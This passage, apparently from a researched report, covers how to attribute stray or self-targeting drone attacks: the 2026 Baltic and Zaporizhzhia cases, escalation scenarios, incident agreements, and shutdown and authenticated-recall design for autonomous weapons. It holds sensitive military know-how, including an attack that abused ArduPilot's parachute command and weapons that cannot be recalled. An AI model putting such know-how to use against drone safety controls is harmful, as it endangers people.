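Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, suggested after the March incidents that jamming had pushed the drones off course, and Ukraine often gives the same reason. The timing fits, because drones tended to stray when Ukraine was attacking the ports, which Russia has good reason to protect with electronic warfare. The crash sites also fit, because they were scattered across fields, lakes and forests, as one would expect if the drones no longer had a reliable position. But a drone with a faulty compass or a badly planned route might end up in the same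 places, so the scatter alone doesn't establish jamming.

*Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said in May that Russia was spoofing Ukrainian drones so that they would hit the Baltic states. Spoofing could carry a drone that far.

Russia's intent is difficult to establish. Russian crews defending a port may send false positions simply to make drones miss it, and a drone near the Baltic coast that accepts the signal may well fly to Estonia. Its track could look the same as that of a drone that Russia had steered there deliberately. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the Russian orders, or data showing that the false signal changed continually to guide one drone towards one place.

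The hits on the depot in Rēzekne and the power station at Auvere are some evidence that something was aiming the drones, but not strong evidence. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 40 stray drones come down at random, and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting an energy site. At least one will do so about a third of the time, and two or more will about 6 percent of the time. If each drone's chance is 2 percent, the chance of two or more hits rises to 19 percent. The hits also don't show what was aiming the drones. Ukraine had sent drones to attack oil installations, and one with software for recognizing storage tanks could conceivably have found the wrong depot by itself.

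Latvian officials also initially left open the possibility that Russia had launched captured Ukrainian drones as a provocation. In that case, anyone who identified the attacker from the wreckage would have wrongly blamed Ukraine.

**Ukraine planned routes close to the border.** Ust-Luga is a few dozen kilometres from Estonia. Planners who want to avoid Russian air defences may send drones along the edge of Russian territory, where a small error is enough to cross the border. Estonia's list of possible causes included mistakes in setting the route. This explanation fits the Auvere case well, but a small error near the port cannot explain the drone that crashed in southern Lithuania, roughly 600 kilometres away. The explanation is also compatible with jamming, which can more easily push a drone across the border when its route runs close by.

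Russian officials suggested in March that the Baltic states had opened their airspace, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would respond if other countries allowed such flights. The Baltic foreign ministers rejected the allegation in a joint statement on 10 April.

Russia has made two accusations that need different evidence. One is that Ukraine uses NATO airspace to shield its attacks, which Ukraine could do without permission. Some drone tracks are consistent with that. In May, for example, a drone left Finnish airspace towards Russia while Ukraine was attacking Primorsk. But the track would look the same if jamming had pushed the drone into Finland and it had then resumed its course.

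The other accusation, that the Baltic governments agreed to the flights, has much less support. A drone's flight track cannot show whether a government agreed to the flight, and Russia has offered no public proof that one did. The governments' behaviour is also evidence against the accusation. They closed schools, stopped trains and called in fighters that destroyed the drones, and Latvia's government fell after one drone got through. A government that had secretly approved the flights might protest for show, but it would be unlikely to take measures like these.

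Investigators have established little about what caused the incidents. Ukraine has admitted that some of the drones were its own, and physical identification supports this in Finland. Officials have established where several drones crossed the border, and they regard at least two as probably Russian rather than stray Ukrainian drones. Jamming, perhaps combined with routes close to the border, is the most plausible general explanation for the Ukrainian drones, but it does not establish what happened to any particular one. Russia may have deliberately redirected some of them, but this is unproven.

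Several governments blamed Russia anyway. Siliņa said that the Rēzekne incident was a consequence of Russia's war, wherever the drones came from. That is a reasonable judgement about responsibility for the war, but because it does not depend on the forensic evidence, it cannot help anyone work out who or what was steering the drones.

### A known owner and a disputed route

On 18 October a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unhurt. Ukraine apologized the same day, which settled whose drone it was. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian foreign ministry said Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone and offered to share information.

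Lithuania and Poland, which are allies, then disagreed about where the drone had come from. Lithuanian officials said it had entered from Poland. Sources in Poland's defence ministry told the broadcaster Polsat News that somebody had launched it inside Lithuania, about 30 kilometres from the Polish border, and it had never been in Polish airspace. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian minister calls Polish report on drone launch a misunderstanding* (2026) adds that Kaunas promised to send Poland data through a secure channel.

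If the launch site was in Lithuania, as the Polish version had it, then either the Lithuanian government had permitted an attack from its territory, which Kaunas denied, or somebody had smuggled an armed drone into the country. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, was more careful than the anonymous sources and said officials were examining several scenarios (Anwer, 2026, *Poland probes Ukrainian drone crash after Lithuania reports airspace breach*).

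The limits of radar may account for the Polish report. A radar may first detect a low-flying drone 30 kilometres beyond the border, and the record will look much like a launch from that spot. The drone could have flown there through Poland, missed by Polish radar, or come from Belarus. Another radar might have recorded the missing part of the route, which is a good reason for the two countries to combine their data before either makes an accusation.

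Both governments also had something to lose. Poland would have to explain how an armed drone had crossed its airspace unnoticed, a year after Russian drones had entered the country. Lithuania would have to explain a secret launch site. Either account could still be true, but these interests make shared raw data more useful than further statements.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

The evidence on control is much better for a Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall nearby and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators in a New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

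Nobody seriously disputes the owner here. The investigators' main question was whether a pilot had flown the drone into the wall, and they combined several pieces of evidence to answer it:

1. **No control antenna.** The drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so a pilot could not have flown them by radio. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead and don't need such an antenna, so this alone does not rule out a pilot.
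2. **No transmissions.** The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). A pilot needs live pictures to steer into a target. Meduza's list of the evidence mentions no cable that could have carried them.
3. **A camera and a computer.** Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is powerful enough to analyse video. Russia and Ukraine had already used such software to keep a drone locked on to a target after a pilot had chosen it. The computer therefore doesn't prove that software chose the target.
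4. **Pictures of the terrain.** Nobody had encrypted the computer's memory, so investigators could see stored images of the ground, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. A drone that navigates like this does not depend on satellite signals, which makes spoofing an unlikely explanation.
5. **Target-recognition software.** The investigators said that the code revealed which types of object the drone would recognize and attack, such as propane tanks.

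The first two findings together are strong evidence that nobody could have steered the drone in its last seconds or called it off, because it had neither a radio link nor a cable. The software helps to show which of two kinds of drone that fly without a pilot this was. One kind flies to fixed coordinates and explodes there, whatever it finds, while the other looks for a suitable target when it arrives. The recognition code is good evidence that this drone was the second kind.

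None of this suggests that the attack happened without orders. The drone had no antenna, but neither does a landmine, which somebody still has to lay. According to Kramer's sources, people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and the software chose only the exact point of attack once the drone was close. Somebody also had to load the terrain pictures, train the software to recognize propane tanks and launch several drones together, which a malfunction could not have done.

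The pattern of attacks supports the same conclusion. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and local air-defence officials say Russia aimed them at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. A disobedient crew might have carried out one launch, but a series of tests over two months suggests that someone more senior approved them. The drone's memory cannot show which commander that was, or what the commander knew about the people nearby. Establishing that would take documents, witnesses or intercepted messages.

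Software controlled the flight and probably picked the tank, but people picked the petrol station, so the headline's claim that AI guided the drone "entirely" is too broad. Under the US directive, an operator who selects a "specific target group" may still be using a semi-autonomous weapon, and the tanks at one station might count as such a group. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool", which gives the people who prepared it a larger role.

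The Insider reports that the drone could not manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station and exploded short of its target. Its operators probably did not intend it to explode there, though attacking a petrol station in a city was bound to endanger people nearby. Witnesses who believed that Russia had ordered the attack were right, even if they imagined a pilot at the controls.

The case is weakest on this particular drone. Kramer reports that a forensic team examined its wreckage, but Meduza points out that the wreckage does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed the model. This is useful support from outside Ukraine, but only for the claim that the other two drones contained the hardware. Nvidia did not examine the software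 and says it cannot trace each unit after resellers have sold it.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. Other Russian drones make the account more plausible. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes intercepted V2U drones that also lacked the parts for operator control and carried a computer able to run recognition software. But that analysis also relied on Ukrainian technical work, so it is not a fully independent check.

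### Missing, partial and late evidence

An attack drone usually destroys much of the evidence about itself because its memory sits close to its warhead. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical. For example, if a software fault stopped the warhead from going off, that fault would be more common among the intact drones than among those that hit their targets. Shooting a drone down protects people but scatters the evidence, as the week-long search for fragments in Latvia showed.

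The people who hold the evidence often have an interest in what it shows. Ukraine has good reason to publicize Russian weapons that kill without a pilot, and it has been testing self-targeting drones of its own. It also benefits when people attribute its stray drones to Russian jamming. A government can also have an interest in how its own failures are judged. Latvia's army reviewed its response to the Rēzekne drones and found shortcomings, but the final report is secret because it drew on classified documents and procedures, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026). Latvians therefore cannot check whether the army drew the right lessons, though the secrecy may well be justified, since the report could show an enemy where the defences are weak.

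Showing evidence to outsiders helps, even when they can check only part of it. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine could let foreign laboratories copy the memory of an intact drone, so that they could confirm what the recognition code does without trusting Ukraine's description of it.

Even good evidence tends to arrive after officials have had to act.

| Incident | Early decision | Later finding |
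|---|---|---|
| Rēzekne depot, 7 May | The defence minister resigned within days | By July the army's review had found shortcomings |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July | Air defences had to respond within minutes | The evidence of self-targeting became public on 24 August |
| Lithuania, 15 September | Jets shot the drone down about 20 minutes after detection | A day later the president called it "most likely" Russian |
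| Eastern Latvia, 18 October | Searchers stopped after two days | Somebody found wreckage on 24 October |
| Latvia, 1 November | The army warned residents and sent an interceptor | Two days later the army called it probably Russian |

In the October case in Latvia, the armed forces received a report of a sound like an explosion in Liepna parish, near the Russian border. They checked surveillance data and searched the area with the police, but found too little to confirm what had happened. Daily Baltic's *Authorities find foreign drone wreckage in Alūksne forest* (2026) reports that they did not send a phone alert because they could not conclusively identify the drone or confirm a threat.

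Lithuania had a similar problem that morning with the Ukrainian drone that damaged the car. Its crisis chief, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, said alerts came late because the military was still assessing whether the threat was real. Some districts on the drone's path received no alerts.

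## How a misread attack affects a crisis between states

In a crisis, officials who act before the evidence arrives may do more harm than the attack itself. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Washington could easily have taken this for a Soviet decision to start fighting. According to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), the shootdown nearly led to American strikes on air-defence sites on the island. President Kennedy held back, but said that the United States should bomb the sites if anyone fired on more of its aircraft.

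People fired that missile, but a weapon that attacks without orders could put a government in the same position. If the government wrongly believes the other side ordered the attack, it may retaliate against leaders who never chose to fight. But uncertainty about the cause can also help a leader avoid war, by allowing them to say that the attack was probably an accident and needs no military response.

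### A malfunction that nobody can check

Leys explores both effects through invented crises, meant as illustrations, not predictions. In one, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian-Turkish border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace with several prominent politicians on board. The Russian military says it doesn't know why the system fired but suspects that the automatic targeting malfunctioned, which nobody can check. Turkey, a NATO member, demands American military action against Russia, and the American public strongly supports Turkey.

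Leys argues that the possible malfunction gives the United States a better choice than striking Russian forces in Syria or flatly refusing to help an ally. American officials could say that no one is to blame for an accident, so it does not require a military response. They could instead call for international inspections of the system or for Russia to withdraw its batteries from the area.

Russia's claim that the attack was an accident can work even if it is a lie, because Washington only has to find it useful. But Turkey has lost several politicians and has much less reason to accept it. Leys concedes that leaders may hold a weapon's owner responsible whether or not the attack was an accident, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. In the longer term, if governments routinely accept such claims, an attacker can strike deliberately and blame the software.

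### When the only loss is a machine

Another of Leys's scenarios takes place over disputed islands in the South China Sea, where China has announced that it will police the airspace. An American F-35 fighter flies through with four autonomous escort drones. A Chinese drone harasses the group and comes so close that one escort's software calculates that the F-35 is in imminent danger. The escort is too close to the F-35 to fire, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols.

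Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. When Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, the American public protested loudly. When China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December, the public hardly reacted. Lin-Greenberg makes a similar comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

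Real incidents differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg set up a comparison in which only the aircraft changed. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as a US military planning cell during a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four of the teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, with all four people on board killed. The teams had 30 minutes to plan a response.

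| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces into Katunia to recover remains or wreckage | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |
| Showed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," but several participants worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

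Seven teams is a small sample. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore don't seem to be the only reason officers treat the two kinds of aircraft differently.

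Katunia's attack was deliberate, so these experiments don't show how officers respond to a possible accident. They also concern what the victim lost, whereas in most erratic attacks the machine is the attacker. If a drone killed a patrol by mistake, the victims' government would have lost soldiers, and nothing in Lin-Greenberg's results suggests that officers would show restraint.

Governments may also take more risks when they can lose a machine without losing a crew. Leys expects leaders to send uncrewed patrols where they would not have sent pilots, which could make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". In a talk summarized in *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, Lin-Greenberg called this a moral hazard and similarly predicted more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Rivals may also shoot down drones more readily because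 they expect little retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame.

Incidents that are individually less dangerous can still raise the total risk if they happen more often. Suppose two countries have ten incidents a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 3 percent chance of starting a wider conflict. The yearly chance of at least one such conflict is about 26 percent. If drones reduce the danger of each incident to 1 percent but raise the number of incidents to 50, the yearly chance rises to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

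### Weapons that cannot be recalled

Leys's most pessimistic scenario begins when an American drone attacks a Chinese air-defence radar that its software has classified as hostile. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that could have shown why they fired. In the war that follows, each side wrecks many of the satellites and command posts that the other relies on in the Pacific. Before losing its satellites, the United States sends out a few autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they encounter.

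Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. During negotiations, one of the submersibles, which has no contact with its commanders, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the submersibles until they restore their satellites. China breaks off the talks.

Leys uses this scenario to illustrate an argument by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies. Schelling held that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats. "Stop fighting or we will sink your ships" works only if the other side believes that its ships will be sunk if it keeps fighting and spared if it stops.

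The force of the threat therefore depends on how much more a state expects to lose by fighting on than by stopping. Suppose China expects to lose five ships in the next month if it keeps fighting. If the United States can recall its submersibles, a ceasefire saves all five. If it cannot, and China expects to lose four ships even during a ceasefire, stopping saves only one. China expects the same losses from fighting on in both cases, but it has much less reason to stop in the second.

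In the case of the air-defence battery, Russia could calm the crisis by convincing others that it had suffered an accident. Honesty has a different effect here, because the more firmly China believes that Washington has lost contact with its submersibles, the less it can rely on any American promise about them.

People have also fought on after a peace. Some Japanese soldiers held out long after the Second World War, but Leys considers them essentially harmless, so Japan could still give a credible assurance of peace. The Battle of New Orleans is an example from *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. British and American troops fought the battle in 1815, after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly, but a messenger could at least reach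 them eventually.

In the scenario, the United States sent out its submersibles without a time limit. A timer that disarmed them after ten days would have saved the cruiser, but it would also have weakened the American threat if the war had gone on.

### How long a government can wait

A government can investigate an ambiguous attack only if it thinks waiting is safe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, so war happens only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Where stability is weak, leaders may mistake one stray missile for the start of a larger attack and fire while they still can.

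In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, not an attack, and he was right. Horowitz warns that a future officer might trust the software more than Petrov did, or that a military with too much confidence in its software might leave nobody on watch.

Horowitz finds plausible arguments both for and against the view that AI will make nuclear war more likely. Better surveillance could help a country find its enemy's missile launchers and submarines, which might frighten the enemy into using them early. Faster conventional fighting could leave leaders less time to think. But militaries have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, and quicker detection of a launch could give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which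 arguments are right, because nuclear forces have barely begun to adopt the newer kinds of AI.

Horowitz theorizes that the countries taking the greatest risks will mainly be those less confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident country has little to gain from risky automation, while a more vulnerable one, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find it tempting. Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people tend to trust a new technology too much.

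The same pressure exists without nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that a clash between the American and Chinese navies could escalate very quickly, because a fleet that fires missiles first may gain a decisive advantage within minutes. An admiral who believes this will not wait a week for investigators to examine a drone's memory before deciding whether to fire.

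### Three incidents that did not escalate

Some recent incidents are a partial test of these arguments. In each, a government had to judge whether someone had ordered an attack on its territory, though none involved a weapon that selected its own target.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistan could not have known while the missile was in the air that it had no warhead. Pakistan made the incident public the next day. India acknowledged it on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. Pakistan wanted a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one.

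Pakistan held back for two days before it heard India's explanation, so the explanation cannot account for Pakistan's restraint. It probably mattered more that the missile came alone, did little damage and arrived at a fairly calm time. An Indian government that wanted a war would be very unlikely to start it with a single unarmed missile.

Eight months later, on 15 November 2022, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from Ukraine. Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine that day, and early news reports said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert. But the next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO said that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Zelensky insisted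 the missile was not Ukrainian.

In this case Poland, the victim, suggested that the strike was an accident, and Ukraine, the missile's apparent owner, denied it. That made the explanation much more credible than if Ukraine had offered it as an excuse. Poland and its allies also had their own tracking data and a day to study it, with no second missile strike to press them into responding sooner. If they had retaliated against Russia that evening, they would have attacked a country that had probably not fired the missile.

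On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot down several of them. Many were unarmed decoys, and nobody died. Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, and its ally Belarus said that electronic jamming had sent drones off course. President Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected this. The number of drones is some evidence against an accident, but one source of jamming could divert a whole group.

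Poland believed that Russia had acted deliberately but did not attack it. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO reinforced its eastern defences. Leaders can therefore avoid escalation even when they believe an attack was deliberate. A response that protects their people without striking the other country can be enough, as the Baltic governments also found when they shot down stray drones in 2026.

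The owner's claim of an accident apparently did little to prevent escalation in any of these cases. Limited damage and time to think did more. Pakistan and Poland also knew that retaliation could lead to war with a nuclear power.

But we cannot judge how often misread attacks lead to war from incidents that ended quietly. In August 1964 American forces in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. CNAS's 2024 report describes the attack as apparently imaginary, a product of high tension, bad weather and false radar returns. The reported attack led to a major American escalation against North Vietnam. The report adds that the US defence secretary seems to have lied to Congress in pursuit of deeper involvement. Leaders who want a war can evidently use uncertainty about an attack, as can those who want to avoid one.

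### What makes an accident claim credible

A government can easily claim that an attack was a malfunction, and one that ordered the attack may have as much reason to say so as one that did not. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Claims about software are especially hard to check. Investigators of the Lohatla accident could examine sheared pins, but a software fault may leave the hardware intact and never recur, and the owner can alter the code before showing it to anyone.

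Suppose a government initially thinks an attack is equally likely to have been an accident or ordered by the machine's owner. It expects the owner to claim a malfunction 95 percent of the time after an accident and 80 percent of the time after an attack the owner ordered. Hearing the claim then raises the government's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 percent.

An offer to let outsiders examine the weapon and its logs is much better evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of owners who honestly claim a malfunction would make this offer, but only 5 percent of those who lie about one. The offer raises the probability of an accident to 93 percent, and a refusal lowers it to 33 percent. An honest owner may still have good military reasons to refuse, because its logs could reveal how its weapons find targets or how an enemy could jam them, but refusing would make it look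 guilty.

Other actions can support a claim because a government that had planned the attack would find them costly:

- **An early warning.** The owner calls the other government before the weapon arrives, which gives the target a chance to shoot it down.
- **Standing down similar weapons.** The owner grounds every weapon of the same type or moves them away from the border. If the attack were the start of a war, this would weaken the owner when it most needed its weapons.
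- **Compensation and punishment.** The owner pays the victims and disciplines its own officers. This costs less than giving up weapons and usually takes months, so it is more useful for repairing relations than for stopping immediate retaliation.

India did poorly by this standard. It gave no early warning, did not accept a joint investigation, and changed its explanation from a technical malfunction to human error. The dismissals made the claim more convincing, but they came five months after the crisis.

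### The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement to help countries prepare for such incidents. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies, gave ships ways to signal what they were doing and set up regular consultations.

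The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. Governments could tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could discuss incidents, perhaps over a hotline. The paper also suggests a rule that an autonomous weapon may fire only after someone has fired at it. If every country followed this rule, two such weapons could meet without exchanging fire.

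Other countries can observe whether a machine follows such rules, even though they cannot inspect its code. The rules would also make accidents easier to recognize. If a country's drone boats have kept their distance from foreign ships for years and one suddenly rams a patrol vessel, the change is some evidence of a fault.

According to CNAS's 2024 report, outsiders can observe a machine's position, movements, markings and broadcasts. They cannot readily verify whether a person or software is controlling it, or when its instructions allow it to fire. A government could therefore order an attack and claim that a software fault had caused the machine to break the rules.

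The 1972 agreement made collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters have continued. According to the 2024 report, countries may set their commitments aside in a serious crisis, and a breach could then become an excuse to escalate.

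Extending the old rules to uncrewed machines would still close a gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, and a collision brought the drone down. CNAS (2024) notes that the fighter's behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. Extended rules would have made the violation clear, but they probably would not have stopped a pilot who meant to interfere.

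The 2024 report's most relevant recommendation for attacks that nobody ordered is a way for an owner to signal that it has lost control of a machine. A government could send that signal falsely, but the agreement could discourage lying by allowing the other side to destroy any machine its owner has declared out of control, so that using the signal would mean giving up the weapon.

In Leys's scenarios, the agreement would help most with the robot wingman, since rules about distance might have prevented the ramming. After the air-defence battery fired, consultations could give Russia an established way to present its evidence, but Turkey would still have to decide whether to believe it. The agreement would help least with the submersibles. If the United States declared them out of control, China could try to sink them, but would first have to find them.

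There has been little preparation for such an agreement. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea, and its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems that day than in all the years before. In the 2026 article, Horowitz still supports the agreement but expects it to work best in peacetime.

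In May 2026 CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* argued that talks could help the United States and China distinguish accidents from intended uses of AI weapons. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. China's one-page statement had few details, so it is hard to tell whether the channel would help after a weapon attacked by mistake.

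In November, the US Treasury secretary announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Human involvement alone would not have prevented the incidents in Pakistan and Poland, since people were already in charge of those weapons when they were launched.

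## Fail-safe and shutdown mechanisms

Agreements between governments may limit the consequences of an unintended attack, but somebody or something still has to stop the machine. A shutdown button works only if somebody realizes that the machine has stopped following orders, and a crew that trusts its machine will press it too late.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates the delay with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Automatic safety systems and the plant's operators all reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators could not tell that two valves were in the wrong position, because a repair tag covered one indicator light and another light had failed. They discovered one valve after eight minutes and the other after two hours and 20 minutes.

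A "runaway" machine gun keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, so the gunner knows at once that something is wrong. Common Dreams (2021) notes that the gunner can break the ammunition belt or point the gun in a safe direction, and argues that autonomous weapons by definition lack this safeguard. This claim is too broad, since the US definition includes weapons that an operator can override. But an autonomous weapon is designed to fire without anyone pulling a trigger, so its operator has no equally simple sign of a fault.

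According to the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to act and a mechanism for intervening. A manual cut-off and a recall order both depend on all three. Other stops respond to something the machine can measure, such as radio silence, elapsed time, its position or the number of rounds it has fired. They stop a faulty machine without anyone having to find the fault, but they will also stop a machine that is working properly.

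### How much harm a machine can do before it stops

Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing weapon could do before an operator corrects it. It depends on the weapon's power, its rate of attack, its ammunition, its reach and the delay before correction. A simple upper limit on the number of unwanted attacks is:

attack rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop)

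Suppose a robot can attack three times a minute. Its operator takes 90 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 60 seconds to decide what to do. The command takes five seconds to arrive, and the robot takes another five to stop. The total is 160 seconds, enough for eight attacks. A radio and a cut-off that worked twice as fast would save only five seconds, a quarter of the time between attacks. An operator who noticed the fault in half the time would save 45 seconds and prevent about two attacks.

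The formula has to use the weapon's highest possible rate, since a fault may well cause it to fire at that rate. At Lohatla, the gun fired its whole burst in about a second, so no crew could have pressed a button in time. The formula sets no limit if nobody notices the fault or the command never arrives. In that case the robot stops when it runs out of ammunition, power or permitted time.

One software fault may also affect many machines at once. Ten identical robots with the same fault could make 80 unwanted attacks in those 160 seconds. Scharre therefore advises armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of the same type in operation.

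### Manual cut-off

A good manual cut-off breaks the circuit that fires the weapon rather than sending a stop command to the weapon's computer. The ICRC describes an American standard that requires a similar cut-off for industrial robots. Pressing the emergency stop overrides every other control and cuts power to the moving parts, and the robot stays off until a person resets it by hand.

Most of today's supervised autonomous weapons are on crewed ships, bases or vehicles. Scharre considers this an important safeguard, because the commands travel by wire and the crew can physically disable the weapon. An operator far away must rely on software and a radio link, and the same fault or hacker that caused the attack may block the command to stop. A switch on the robot's hull would be little use to the patrol in the ditch while its gun was firing at them.

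A software command may also do less than its name suggests. *Mission (Im)possible* (2026), a study of logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots, describes a case in which an operator pauses a mission to avoid an obstacle. The drone switches to "hold" mode but may keep approaching the obstacle. An operator who trusted the display would think the drone had stopped. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that operators depend on the same interface to monitor a system and to deactivate it, so a misleading display can undermine both tasks.

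### Authenticated recall

A recall cancels an attack after launch. Authentication lets the machine check that the order comes from its owner. A typical sequence would be:

1. A commander cancels the attack, and the operator enters the recall.
2. The control station numbers the message and calculates a code from the message and a secret key.
3. The machine repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It accepts the recall if the codes match and it has not received that number before, which prevents an enemy from replaying an old message.
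4. The machine disarms its warhead, turns away and sends a confirmation.

Without authentication, an enemy can use a drone's safety commands to attack it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes how Kim and colleagues tested the parachute command in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the parachute should not open while the drone is climbing. The software did not enforce this rule, so an attacker who could send commands could open the parachute during a climb. Authentication would block such an attacker, but the software would also need to check flight conditions before opening the parachute to protect the drone from its own operator's mistakes.

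A recall can work seconds before impact if somebody is watching. Scharre recounts an American attack on a suspected radar site in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An officer in an F-15E was steering a bomb using the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The officer only had to see that the target was wrong, not diagnose a malfunction. A crew can do this only if the weapon sends back pictures and somebody looks at them.

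*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) puts the transmission delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers six kilometres in two minutes.

If the link has failed, a recall order won't reach the machine. The operator may not be able to tell whether the order arrived, because a missing confirmation could mean either that the machine never received it or that the machine obeyed and its reply got lost. Some weapons have no recall function. Scharre notes that operators may be unable to call back a Harpy in flight, even though it can spend more than two and a half hours searching for radars.

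### What a machine does when it loses its link

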